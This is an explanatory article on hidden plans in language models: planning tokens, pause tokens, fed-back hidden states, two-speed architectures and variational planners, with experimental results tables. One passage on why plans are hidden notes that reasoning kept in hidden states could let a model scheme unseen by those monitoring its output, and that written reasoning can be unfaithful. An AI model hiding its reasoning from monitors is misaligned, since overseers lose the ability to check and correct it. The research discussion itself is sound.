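# Hidden plans in language models: planning tokens, latent variables and two-speed architectures

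## What is a plan that is not written in words?

Large language models generate text one small piece at a time, but many of their tasks take several steps. A subgoal is an intermediate result that a system aims for on the way to its final goal. A model can write its subgoals out in words. It can also carry guidance for its next steps in a special symbol, a vector of numbers, or a part of the network that changes more slowly than the rest. A latent plan is information inside a model that shapes several later steps and that the model does not write out as text. The word "plan" here does not imply deliberation or awareness.

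### Tokens, layers and the limit on serial work

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this network design step by step. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sums then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. A feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. The network's intermediate vectors are called its hidden states. After the last layer, an output step converts the final position's hidden state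 into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model, and that number limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. A longer prompt adds work that the network does in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit, because attention in each layer can use only what the layer below has produced. A calculation in which every operation needs the previous result can therefore run out of layers.

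Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, loosens this limit. Each intermediate result the model writes is fed back in as a token, so all the layers can work on it again. Li and colleagues proved that a Transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute in a fixed number of stages. If it writes T steps first, and its embedding size grows slowly with the length of the input, it can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) accordingly treats the length of a model's output as a computational resource.

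The proof concerns what a network could compute at best. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested what models do in practice, giving 800 grade-school maths problems to three open models from 2024 with 28 to 64 layers. The models got between 14% and 40% right when they had to answer directly, within 32 tokens, and between 74% and 94% when they had room for written reasoning. On two multiple-choice tests, mostly of factual knowledge and science, written reasoning added less than five percentage points. This fits the idea that written steps help where the work is serial. But the theorem that motivated the experiment, by Chen, Peng and Wu, guarantees failure only for prompts longer than any that could physically exist, as Kurtulush acknowledges. Theory explains the direction of the effect much better than its size, and the models' training on worked solutions may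 account for part of the gap.

### One word problem in four forms

*Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (Wang, Caccia and colleagues, 2023) includes a short word problem. Chenny is 10, Alyana is four years younger than Chenny, and Anne is two years older than Alyana. How old is Anne? Alyana's age, 6, is the subgoal, and Anne's age, 8, is the answer.

With written subgoals, the model writes one line calculating Alyana's age as 10 − 4 = 6, another adding 2 to get Anne's, and then the answer. Anyone can check the 6 in the text, or change it to a 7 before the model continues and see whether the answer becomes 9.

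A planning token is a marker placed in front of each of those lines to signal what kind of step follows. It is a new entry in the vocabulary, and the model learns its embedding during training. In the simplest scheme that Wang and colleagues tried, each arithmetic operation has its own token, so the line about Alyana begins with the token for subtraction and the line about Anne with the one for addition. The researchers insert the tokens into the training solutions. Afterwards the model generates each token itself before writing the line, so the token holds the choice of what kind of step to take, while the arithmetic is still written out. Other schemes in the same paper sort steps by the similarity of their hidden states, and a token then means something like "a step of type 3", with no human word attached.

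A plan can also be a latent variable, a vector that never appears in the data and that the model infers to explain or guide the text. Wang and colleagues obtain these vectors with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to compress data and rebuild it. They average the hidden states over the line about Alyana, and an encoder compresses the average into a small vector. A decoder tries to reconstruct the average from a blend of a few learned prototypes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell-curve distribution, which pushes the vector to keep the most important differences between steps. Finally, the method assigns each step to its strongest prototype and gives that prototype a planning token.

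A model that skipped this rounding could write its solution guided by the vector itself. A single vector might cover the whole problem and mean something like "down from Chenny, then up to Anne", but that English version would be a guess, since the plan is only a row of numbers. A practical difficulty is that the model can infer the vector from the finished solution during training, but a new problem has no solution yet, so the model has to predict the vector from the question.

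A model with a two-speed design need not write anything before the answer. A fast module revises its hidden state at every step, while a slow module keeps its state fixed for several steps and then updates it from the fast module's result. For example, the slow state might represent "find Alyana's age" while the fast state settles on 6, and then "add Anne's two years" while the fast state settles on 8. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with this layout, but it was trained on Sudoku, mazes and grid puzzles, so the Alyana example is only an illustration. Experiments would be needed to show whether trained states divide the work this way.

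### Why hide a plan, and why write one

The usual complaint about written reasoning is that it takes a lot of computation, since every token requires a full pass through the network. The paper on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model calls chain of thought "a crutch" that slows responses and lets one misplaced step derail the rest. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that long written rationales may be unfaithful, meaning that the text need not match the computation behind the answer.

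Text also carries little information per token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token carries about 15 bits, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 40,960 bits, or about 2,700 times as much. This comparison is of storage capacity and doesn't show how much of that capacity a trained network uses.

Teaching a model to write out its steps can also take a lot of work, because a person or a stronger model has to produce worked solutions for it to learn from. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from about 1,000 puzzles and their answers, without intermediate steps. A network that updates its hidden state repeatedly can also do more computation for one answer without generating any words.

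Not every kind of hidden plan brings all of these benefits. Planning tokens provide guidance and a little extra computation before each step, but they make the output longer, by six tokens per step in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues. Training with them also still requires worked solutions. Of the four kinds, only the two-speed design can save tokens, do without labelled steps and add computation together, but it also leaves a reader the least to inspect.

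Written plans are useful because people can read them. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) contrasts chain-of-thought steps, which anyone can observe directly, with planning that takes place entirely in a model's hidden activations. *Learning to Ponder* (2025), which studies reasoning in hidden states, acknowledges that such reasoning remains harder to interpret than text. Safety researchers care about this because unwritten planning could let a model scheme without alerting whoever monitors its output, as Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

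### Three things that "hierarchy" can mean

Descriptions of hidden plans often involve a hierarchy with a higher and a lower level. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* says in its abstract that the high-level module is responsible for "slow, abstract planning", and later that this module "directs the overall problem-solving strategy".

The speed claim is that the high-level state changes less often than the low-level state, which anyone can verify from the code. The abstraction claim is that the high-level state represents what many concrete steps have in common. For example, "subtract to find the younger person's age" fits any names and numbers, while "10 − 4 = 6" fits only Chenny and Alyana. The direction claim is that the high-level state determines what the low level does next, so a different high-level state would have led to a different subgoal.

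A system can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose a slow state stores only a copy of the running total, 6, and refreshes it every fourth step. The state is slow, but it is no more abstract than the total itself, and it has no effect on the output if the fast module doesn't use it. Now suppose a network works out again at every token that the problem concerns ages. That information is abstract, but it is recomputed as often as everything else in the network, and it may have no effect on the text. A controller that set each digit as the model wrote it would fully control the output without being slow or abstract.

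Neuroscience, which inspired the two-speed puzzle models, has had the same trouble with the word "hierarchy". Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *'Hierarchy' in the organization of brain networks*, count at least four inconsistent uses and recommend more specific terms. Their main example is a famous wiring diagram of the monkey visual system, which ranks areas by the cortical layers in which connections begin and end. Audiences often take it to show the order in which areas process a signal, but its levels are a poor guide to when each area responds. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe a visual area called V4 that is in the middle of the hierarchy when areas are ranked by what they represent, but near the top when they are ranked by how central they are in the network of connections.

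Speed and abstraction may still go together in practice. *Is There Evidence for a Rostral-Caudal Gradient in Fronto-Striatal Loops* reviews one account of the frontal cortex in which longer timescales accompany more abstract control of action. The robot study *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* takes up the hypothesis that different speeds cause a division of labour between levels. But speed and division of labour are different things, so an experiment could find one without the other.

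Engineers met a similar problem in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards and a "manager" network can set subgoals for a "worker" network, as the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains. In one such system, the subgoal is a vector giving the direction in which the worker should move the system's state. Having a manager and a worker does not guarantee that the goals mean anything. The paper that introduced this system, *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), warns that if the manager learned only from the worker's training signal, its goals would lose all meaning and become "just internal latent variables". The remedy was to train the manager separately, on whether the state's movement over a fixed number of steps matched the goal and led to better results than expected.

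A two-speed model has parts that run at different speeds by design. Showing that the slower part is more abstract and that it directs the faster part requires separate evidence for each claim, and a high test score isn't enough to establish either.

### Ablations, probes and causal interventions

Most of the available evidence comes from three kinds of experiment.

An ablation removes or replaces one component, for example by giving every step the same planning token, and measures how much the result changes. It can show that performance depends on the component, but not what the component represents. If researchers retrain the altered system, other parts may take over the component's function.

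A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a property, such as whether the next step is a subtraction. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe may also fail just because it is too simple, even if the information is present.

In a causal intervention, researchers change a hidden state during a run and measure the effect on the output. For example, when Hanna and Ameisen switched off a model's internal features for "accountant", the correct article "an" became less likely. This shows that the output depends on the changed state in that setting. But the change may put the network in conditions that never arise in normal use, and a state is not a plan just because the output depends on it.

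Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter standard on that last point. An internal representation counts as a plan for a word only if it causes the model to produce both that word later and a context that leads up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin may well cause the last word, but the model would probably have written "is" anyway, so this need not be planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar test, in which suppressing the representation has to change both the future word and at least one word in between. In the problem about Chenny, a representation of Anne's age would have to affect the line about Alyana as well as the final 8 to qualify as a plan.

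## What do planning tokens and pause tokens add to a model's reasoning?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested planning tokens, the markers that signal what kind of step follows, on Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on the versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the three models and three sets of maths problems. The markers may help by guiding each step, or simply by giving the network more positions to compute on before it produces the next words.

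### How a step gets its type

A program first splits each worked solution at its line breaks and treats every line as a step. The arithmetic scheme has one token per operation, so a line with both an addition and a multiplication gets two tokens. The scheme is easy to read but crude. Doubling a number can be written as an addition or a multiplication, so two lines that do the same thing may get different tokens. The scheme also doesn't help with questions that involve no arithmetic.

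The other two schemes average the hidden states over each line. Because hidden states depend on the preceding text, this average reflects the question and the earlier steps as well as the line itself. One scheme groups similar averages with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and uses the group's number as the step's type. The other uses the variational autoencoder from the previous section. Both schemes used five groups in the main experiments.

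After that, training is ordinary fine-tuning on the marked solutions. The only new parameters are the markers' embeddings, which make up less than 0.001% of the model. For Llama 2, the team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Planning tokens raised the trainable share of the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.343% to 0.344%.

The table gives accuracy in percent. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MATH has competition problems, AQUA has a broader mix of maths questions, and StrategyQA has questions that require several facts in a row. "Identical tokens" is a control with the same new tokens before every step, and "learned types" are the types from the autoencoder.

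| Model | Fine-tuning | GSM8K | MATH | AQUA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | Plain | 12.5 | 1.3 | 27.2 | – |
| | Identical tokens | 15.4 | 2.0 | 35.4 | – |
| | Learned types | 15.8 | 3.3 | 34.3 | – |
| Llama 2, 7B | Plain | 38.2 | 6.5 | 36.6 | 58.4 |
| | Identical tokens | 38.5 | 6.7 | 37.8 | 59.1 |
| | Learned types | 40.0 | 7.0 | 41.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama 2, 13B | Plain | 44.6 | 7.2 | 41.3 | 69.5 |
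| | Identical tokens | 47.9 | 7.9 | 42.5 | 70.3 |
| | Learned types | 50.6 | 8.5 | 43.9 | 72.4 |

### Is it the type or the extra tokens?

On Phi-1.5, almost all of the gain came from the extra tokens. Plain fine-tuning averaged just under 14%, identical tokens 17.6% and learned types 17.8%. Learned types made more difference on Llama 2, where they beat identical tokens in all eight comparisons, by an average of 2.3 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one.

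Some of that lead may depend on the length of the marker. Wang and colleagues tested different lengths on GSM8K with the 7-billion model. With two tokens per step, learned types scored 40.0% and identical tokens 37.9%. The scores were 38.8% and 38.5% with six tokens, and 38.2% and 38.3% with ten. According to its caption, the main results table uses six tokens throughout, but its 40.0% for learned types matches the two-token score. With six tokens for both, the lead shrinks from the table's 1.5 points to 0.3. Both gaps are small next to sampling error. Yu, Su and Abdullah (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Routing*, put the 95% margin for a score in this range at about 2.7 points either way on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

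On the 13-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic scheme lowered accuracy from 44.6% to 41.9% on GSM8K and from 41.3% to 35.8% on AQUA, well below the accuracy with identical tokens. So the model responds to how the steps are grouped, and the human-readable grouping did worst. There was no control that assigned types to steps at random. Such a control would use several distinct tokens, as the real schemes do, but the tokens would carry no information.

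In Llama 2, learned types received about eight times as much attention as identical tokens, but attention weights show only where information could flow, not whether it changes the answer. Learned types also helped most on problems with long solutions. This could be because they guide the model better over many steps, or because solutions with more steps contain more extra tokens.

The types probably added a point or two on Llama 2, but those models are now outdated. Yu and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, reaches 46.0% on GSM8K, slightly more than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored.

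### Pause tokens and dots

Pause tokens add extra positions without the guidance that planning tokens provide. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) appended 10 or 50 copies of a single learned token to each question and ignored the model's predictions until the last copy. The token added one embedding of 1,024 numbers to a model with a billion parameters.

The team also put pause tokens into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. They inserted them at random positions, at a rate of 10% of each sequence, and did not penalise the model for failing to predict them. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the billion-parameter model beat its standard counterpart on eight of nine tasks. It scored 18 points higher on SQuAD, which tests finding answers in a passage, and 8 points higher on a test of common sense, but its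 accuracy on GSM8K was only 8.5%, compared with 7.5% for the standard model.

When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, by smaller amounts, and GSM8K got worse. Adding full stops to a standard model's input did nothing. In a fourth arrangement, the team pretrained with pauses and then left them out. This clearly helped on only two tasks, so most of the benefit must come from the delay itself. On GSM8K, ten pauses worked best and fifty erased the gain, so more delay isn't always better. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, so it can't use extra positions added later.

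Pretraining a model again to use pause tokens is expensive, and adding them without that step still doesn't work well. In the 2026 comparison by Yu and colleagues, which gave every method one pass over a small training set, pause tokens raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K only from 46.0% to 46.2% and cut its accuracy on StrategyQA from 47.0% to 24.6%.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested what tokens without any content can do in the best case. They trained a small four-layer Llama-style model from scratch on a task called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, such as 05, 75, 22 and 13, and the model must say whether the digits of any three strings add up to a number ending in zero in every position. Here the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. With lists of twelve strings, the model got 66% right when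 it answered directly, which is close to guessing, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

The dots can help because 3SUM splits into many small, independent calculations. At each dot, one layer can add up one pair of strings, and the next layer can check whether a third string completes the sum. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. To test whether the dots' hidden states contained results of these calculations, the researchers froze the model and retrained only its last attention layer with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of them.

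Whether the dots helped depended on the training data. The models that benefited were trained on an even mix of dots and written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71%, no better than without them. A third group was trained on written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, and eight of nine runs failed to benefit from dots. This may explain why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler tokens in earlier tests that Pfau and colleagues cited, though they warned against assuming that larger models would do no better.

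### Feeding the hidden state back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) changes what goes into the extra positions. Its method, Coconut, uses the model's last hidden state, called a continuous thought, directly as the next input instead of converting it into a token. One special token after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to text, after a fixed number of thoughts in most of the experiments.

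Counting operations shows how this differs from a pause. We can picture the network's computation as a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. Each cell can use only cells in the row below, in its own column or further left. If a model with 12 layers answers a 20-token question directly, it fills 20 × 12 = 240 cells. The longest chain of dependent operations has 12 steps, because each step moves up one row.

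Six pause tokens add six columns and bring the total to 312 cells. The chain still goes from the bottom row to the top once, so it still has 12 links. Six fed-back states also bring the total to 312 cells, but now the top of each column becomes the bottom of the next. The chain climbs the question's last column and then six more, which makes 7 × 12 = 84 links. In general, for L layers, a question of K tokens and M extra positions:

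| What follows the question | Cells | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | K × L | L |
| M pause tokens | (K + M) × L | L |
| M fed-back states | (K + M) × L | (M + 1) × L |
| M written tokens | (K + M) × L | (M + 1) × L |

Pause tokens therefore add parallel computation, and fed-back states add serial depth. Written reasoning adds as much depth as fed-back states, but it sends only a single chosen token back to the first layer at each step. Adding depth takes more time, since Coconut needs n + 1 passes in sequence for n thoughts, even in training, whereas the network can process all the pause tokens at once.

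### What the theory of pause tokens now says

Pfau and colleagues explained that a Transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, even with the extra width from a polynomial number of dots (one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). TC⁰ extends the AC⁰ class from the previous section with gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. Long enough written reasoning can go beyond TC⁰. Pfau and colleagues left open whether dots let a Transformer solve every problem in TC⁰, and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that they do, while confirming the limit.

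*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that networks with fixed numerical precision can compute everything in AC⁰ with a polynomial number of pause tokens, and strictly less without them. Li and colleagues had proved that AC⁰ is the upper limit for direct answers, so pause tokens let a network reach that limit.

Such results depend heavily on the details, as with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Two-layer models in the pause-token paper struggled to learn parity until they had pauses. But *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that no polynomial number of dots is enough for parity, while the number of written steps needed grows only in proportion to the string's length. The proof covers simplified Transformers in which each attention head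 reads a single position, whereas ordinary attention can average over many positions, which makes counting much easier. Still, in that paper's experiment, dots did not extend the lengths at which a model learned parity.

More depth can also expand what a network can compute. *Exact Expressive Power* shows that repeating a Transformer's layers, as well as adding blank tokens, moves it towards the class NC, roughly the problems that a parallel computer can solve very quickly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, that can evaluate a whole graph of calculations in as many rounds as the graph has levels. The construction packs the entire input into one position, so it is weak evidence of what a trained model would do.

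### Does the extra depth get used?

Coconut first trains the model on written step-by-step solutions, then gradually replaces the steps with continuous thoughts. At stage k, one or two continuous thoughts replace each of the first k steps. The loss covers only the remaining text, so training rewards the thoughts for helping to predict what comes next, not for summarising the removed words.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 this way on GSM8K and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and their own ProsQA. ProntoQA puzzles require a chain of deductions, while ProsQA puzzles require finding a route through a branching network of made-up categories. The table gives accuracy in percent.

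| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Pause tokens, no staged training | 16.4 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Staged training, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Staged training, nothing instead of thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

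The main result was on ProsQA, where Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. Hao and colleagues argue that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, and they decode the thoughts into words as evidence. But pause tokens did just as well on ProsQA after the same staged training, and so did a model with nothing in place of the missing steps. The score therefore doesn't depend on feeding the thoughts back into the model, whatever they contain. The staged training explains the gain, and Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not have been the bottleneck on the logic puzzles.

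The GSM8K results are better evidence for serial depth because, with the same staged training, feeding states back into the model scored ten points higher than using pause tokens. Feeding states back scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning, but used about a third as many tokens.

Adding thoughts gives a model more depth but does not always make it more accurate. Accuracy rose when Hao and colleagues went from zero to two thoughts per step. But when *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased Coconut's total from 6 thoughts to 21, accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speed-up fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. The number of layers and positions determines how much depth a network could use, and here training evidently did not teach the model to use the extra depth.

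A more recent method does seem to produce a working chain of thoughts. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains continuous thoughts on graph problems and supervises only the answer at each level of difficulty. In one test, the researchers replaced up to eight thoughts with random noise, let the model recompute the later ones, and then restored the original last thought just before the answer. Accuracy stayed at 99%. A second intervention showed that the earlier thoughts were still necessary. Both results are consistent with each thought helping to produce the next and the last one carrying the result.

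### Tokens with no human meaning

Other researchers have gone back to discrete tokens, but with a vocabulary that the model has to learn. Most of these newer tokens replace the written reasoning step, whereas planning tokens are added to it. *Token Assorted* (2025) compresses every 16 tokens of written reasoning into one of 1,024 learned codes. During training, codes replace a random length of text at the start of the reasoning, and the rest remains text.

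*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) replaces all written reasoning with a short string of reserved tokens, which the model produces before its answer. The tokens have no meaning at first, and the initial training strings are random. Each training example contains the question, a written solution, a string of reserved tokens and the answer. A mask prevents the answer from attending to the written solution, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the hidden states at the reserved tokens. The model is then trained to produce the strings from the question alone, and reinforcement learning favours strings that lead to good answers.

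These tokens belong with the fed-back states in the count above, even though they look like filler. The model picks each one and takes it in again as input, so every token adds another pass through the layers. Ramji and colleagues report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning, with comparable performance on maths, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts. They also found that a few of the tokens account for most of the use, as a few words do in natural language. They interpret this as a sign of meaningful concepts, but uneven use alone doesn't show that a token means anything.

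Yu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether planning tokens help because of their types or because of the extra room they add, since their method adds no positions. It divides the text into chunks of four tokens, picks one of 32 codes for each chunk, and adds that code's vector to the hidden states at one layer. Each training step samples eight sequences of codes and keeps the one that makes the correct text most likely. It then updates the codes, the component that picks them, and the model together. Across six models and four tests, accuracy averaged 6.6 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. Removing particular codes also hurt performance on particular subtasks, such as parts of the procedure for six-digit arithmetic, although nobody had labelled the subtasks.

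Extra width can't explain that gain, so guidance can help by itself. The comparison with other methods is less fair. Token Assorted scored 15.7% on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, against 46.0% for plain fine-tuning, but it needs several passes over a larger and more varied training set than this experiment allowed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new tokens disrupt the patterns a model learned in pretraining, and that overcoming this disruption takes a lot of further training.

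Designs from June 2026 differ in how much of the reasoning a reader could recover. *Tyler* (2026) inserts vectors of different types, which the user never sees, into the text as the model generates it. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) instead turns images of written reasoning into discrete codes and trains them together with a text-recognition decoder that can turn them back into words.

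## Can a model learn to plan from text that nobody has labelled?

Training with planning tokens requires worked solutions that divide neatly into steps, and most text isn't structured that way. An encyclopedia article about a town may describe its location, then its history, then its population. The writer probably planned that order, but the article doesn't label it. A model that learns from such text has to infer the plan as well as learn to use it.

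*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes human writing on the web as a compressed version of the thinking behind it. Its method uses a language model to write out the background knowledge and reasoning missing between one stretch of text and the next, then trains a model on the expanded text. A person can read these inferred thoughts, whereas most other methods infer a vector or a category number.

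### What the training rewards

Call the text x and the hidden plan z. The standard variational method has three parts. An encoder reads the whole text and produces q(z | x), a probability distribution over the plans that could lie behind it. A decoder gives p(x | z), the probability of the text under a given plan. The prior, p(z), is the distribution of plans before the model has seen the text. Training maximises this quantity:

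E over q(z | x) of [log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term, the reconstruction, measures how probable the decoder makes the actual text, given plans sampled from the encoder. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the inferred distribution of plans is from the prior. The first term minus the second is at most the log-probability that the model gives to the text, so raising this difference is a way of fitting the model to the text.

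The divergence limits how much information the encoder can pass to the decoder. Without it, the encoder could copy the whole text into the plan, and the decoder would learn only to copy it back. The divergence also keeps the inferred plans close to the prior, which has to supply the plan when the model writes something new.

### How a strong decoder learns to ignore the plan

An example adapted from Fleuret's *The Free Transformer* (2025) shows what can go wrong. Suppose half of all film reviews are positive and half are negative. Every review has ten words. Each word is either "good" or "bad" and has a 90% chance of matching the review's type. The plan is the type. If the encoder is certain that a review is positive and the prior is 50:50, the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5), or 1 bit.

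Without a plan, a weak decoder that can't use the earlier words needs 1 bit per word. If it is given the type, each word is 90% predictable and takes only 0.47 bits on average, so the plan easily saves more than the 1 bit needed to encode it. A strong decoder can infer the type from the earlier words without a plan. After three "good"s, the probability that the review is positive is already 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³), or 99.9%. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode a review, where lower is better.

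| Decoder | Plan | Reconstruction | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see earlier words | Ignored | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| | Used | 4.69 | 1.00 | 5.69 |
| Sees earlier words | Ignored | 5.69 | 0 | 5.69 |
| | Used | 4.69 | 1.00 | 5.69 |
| | Sent, but the decoder can't use it yet | 5.69 | 1.00 | 6.69 |

With a strong decoder, using the plan brings no advantage. The last row is typical of early training, when the decoder has not yet learned to use the encoder's codes. The encoder can reduce the total fastest by producing the same distribution for every text, which brings the divergence to zero. The plan then carries no information, so using it can't improve the decoder's predictions, a state researchers call posterior collapse.

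*Variational Neural Machine Translation with Normalizing Flows* (2020) points out that Transformers are especially prone to leaving the plan unused because they have so many direct connections to the text. In the paper's preliminary experiments, a Transformer seemed less likely to do this when the plan's code went into the output of its last layer than when the code was the first token.

### Plans made from clusters of sentences

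In *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, Cornille, Moens and Mai (2024) avoid this problem by fixing the contents of the plan before the language model uses it. A program splits Wikipedia articles into sentences, and a pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. K-means clustering then sorts the vectors into 1,024 groups. The centre of each group is an "abstract writing action", meaning roughly "write a sentence of this kind".

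Many of the largest groups match parts of a typical article. One contains population figures, another contains people's birthplaces, and a third contains their education. But some reflect a topic rather than a role in the text, such as a group of sentences about Italian people and places.

The next step is to train a planner, a small separate network that predicts the next action. It takes the vectors of all the sentences so far, adds information about their positions and passes them through a Transformer. It then averages the results and gives each of the 1,024 actions a probability. The planner's first choice was right 24.7% of the time, and the correct action ranked about 36th on average.

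Finally, the team fine-tuned a language model to use the planner's predictions. As the model writes each token of the new sentence, an added component called an adapter inserts a vector for the predicted action into the model's last layers. After a sentence about someone's birthplace, for example, the planner might predict the education action. Fine-tuning uses the planner's own predictions, including its mistakes, so the model learns under the same conditions in which it will later write.

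Cornille and colleagues trained two models, GPT-2 small and the billion-parameter OLMo 1B, on about 285,000 articles. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The "oracle" receives the action that matches the real next sentence.

| Action supplied | GPT-2 | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, without fine-tuning | 32.89 | 13.08 |
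| Always the same action | 26.69 | 11.81 |
| The planner's prediction | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| Oracle | 23.92 | 10.99 |

Most of the drop in perplexity from the first row comes from fine-tuning on Wikipedia, so the second row is the fair baseline. The planner lowered perplexity from that baseline by 1.14 points for GPT-2 and 0.35 for OLMo, just over 40% of the oracle's improvement in both cases.

The oracle chooses its action using a sentence that doesn't exist yet, so no planner could always match it. When the team tried every action at every step, the oracle's action did only about as well as the 18th best, so it isn't the most useful one. Luck explains part of this, since about half of the randomly altered copies of the oracle's vector also beat the original, but the best alternative action beat the best altered copy by a clear margin. A category that describes a sentence well apparently isn't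 always the most helpful one for writing it.

The planner also made the order of topics in generated articles more realistic, but the model didn't follow its plans closely. Only about 20% of the generated sentences belonged to the planned group. When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on oracle actions instead, the share rose to 40% and the order of topics improved further. However, perplexity rose to 26.94, slightly worse than with a fixed action, because wrong plans do more harm to the predictions of a model that relies more on them.

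Cornille and colleagues also argue that a separate planner works better than a language model that predicts its own planning tokens. The model with the separate planner had a perplexity 0.81 to 1.22 points lower. But they trained that model on predicted actions and the one with the built-in planner on oracle actions. In the main GPT-2 experiment, training on predicted actions instead of oracle ones lowered perplexity by 1.39 points, so this difference in training could explain the whole advantage.

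The experiments cover only Wikipedia and don't test whether the plans help a model answer questions or solve problems. A follow-up, *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024), predicts actions several sentences ahead and gives the language model several possible action sequences.

### Planning towards an end point

A planner that looks one sentence ahead has no information about where the text should end. An earlier method called Time Control chooses the end first. Wang, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Language modeling via stochastic processes*, treat a document as a path from a start vector z₀ to an end vector z_T, with one point for each sentence. The path is a Brownian bridge, a random walk with both ends fixed. The point for sentence t follows a bell-curve distribution with this mean and variance:

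mean = (1 − t/T) × z₀ + (t/T) × z_T

variance = t × (T − t) / T

The real vectors have 8, 16 or 32 dimensions, but suppose for simplicity that each is a single number and the path runs from 2 to 12 in ten steps. At step 3, the mean is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 and the variance is 3 × 7 / 10 = 2.1, so a typical path is about 1.4 away from the mean. At step 5, the mean is 7 and the variance reaches its maximum of 2.5. By step 9, the mean is 11 and the variance is only 0.9, because the path has to end at 12.

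To train the encoder, the team takes three sentences in order from one document and calculates where the middle one should lie on the bridge. The encoder learns to place the true middle sentence closer to that point than sentences from other documents. GPT-2 then learns to predict each token from the earlier tokens and the vector of the sentence it belongs to. To write a new document, a program samples a start, an end and a bridge between them, and GPT-2 writes a sentence for each point.

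After publication, the researchers discovered that their original code had not used the end point when generating text. Their corrected paper compares the real bridge with a static version that repeats the start vector for every sentence. In one test, the models had to continue restaurant-search conversations past their natural end. The lengths of the speakers' turns were off by 82% for ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2, by 21% to 42% with the bridge, and by 9% to 16% with the static vector. No method was consistently best at keeping sections in the right order.

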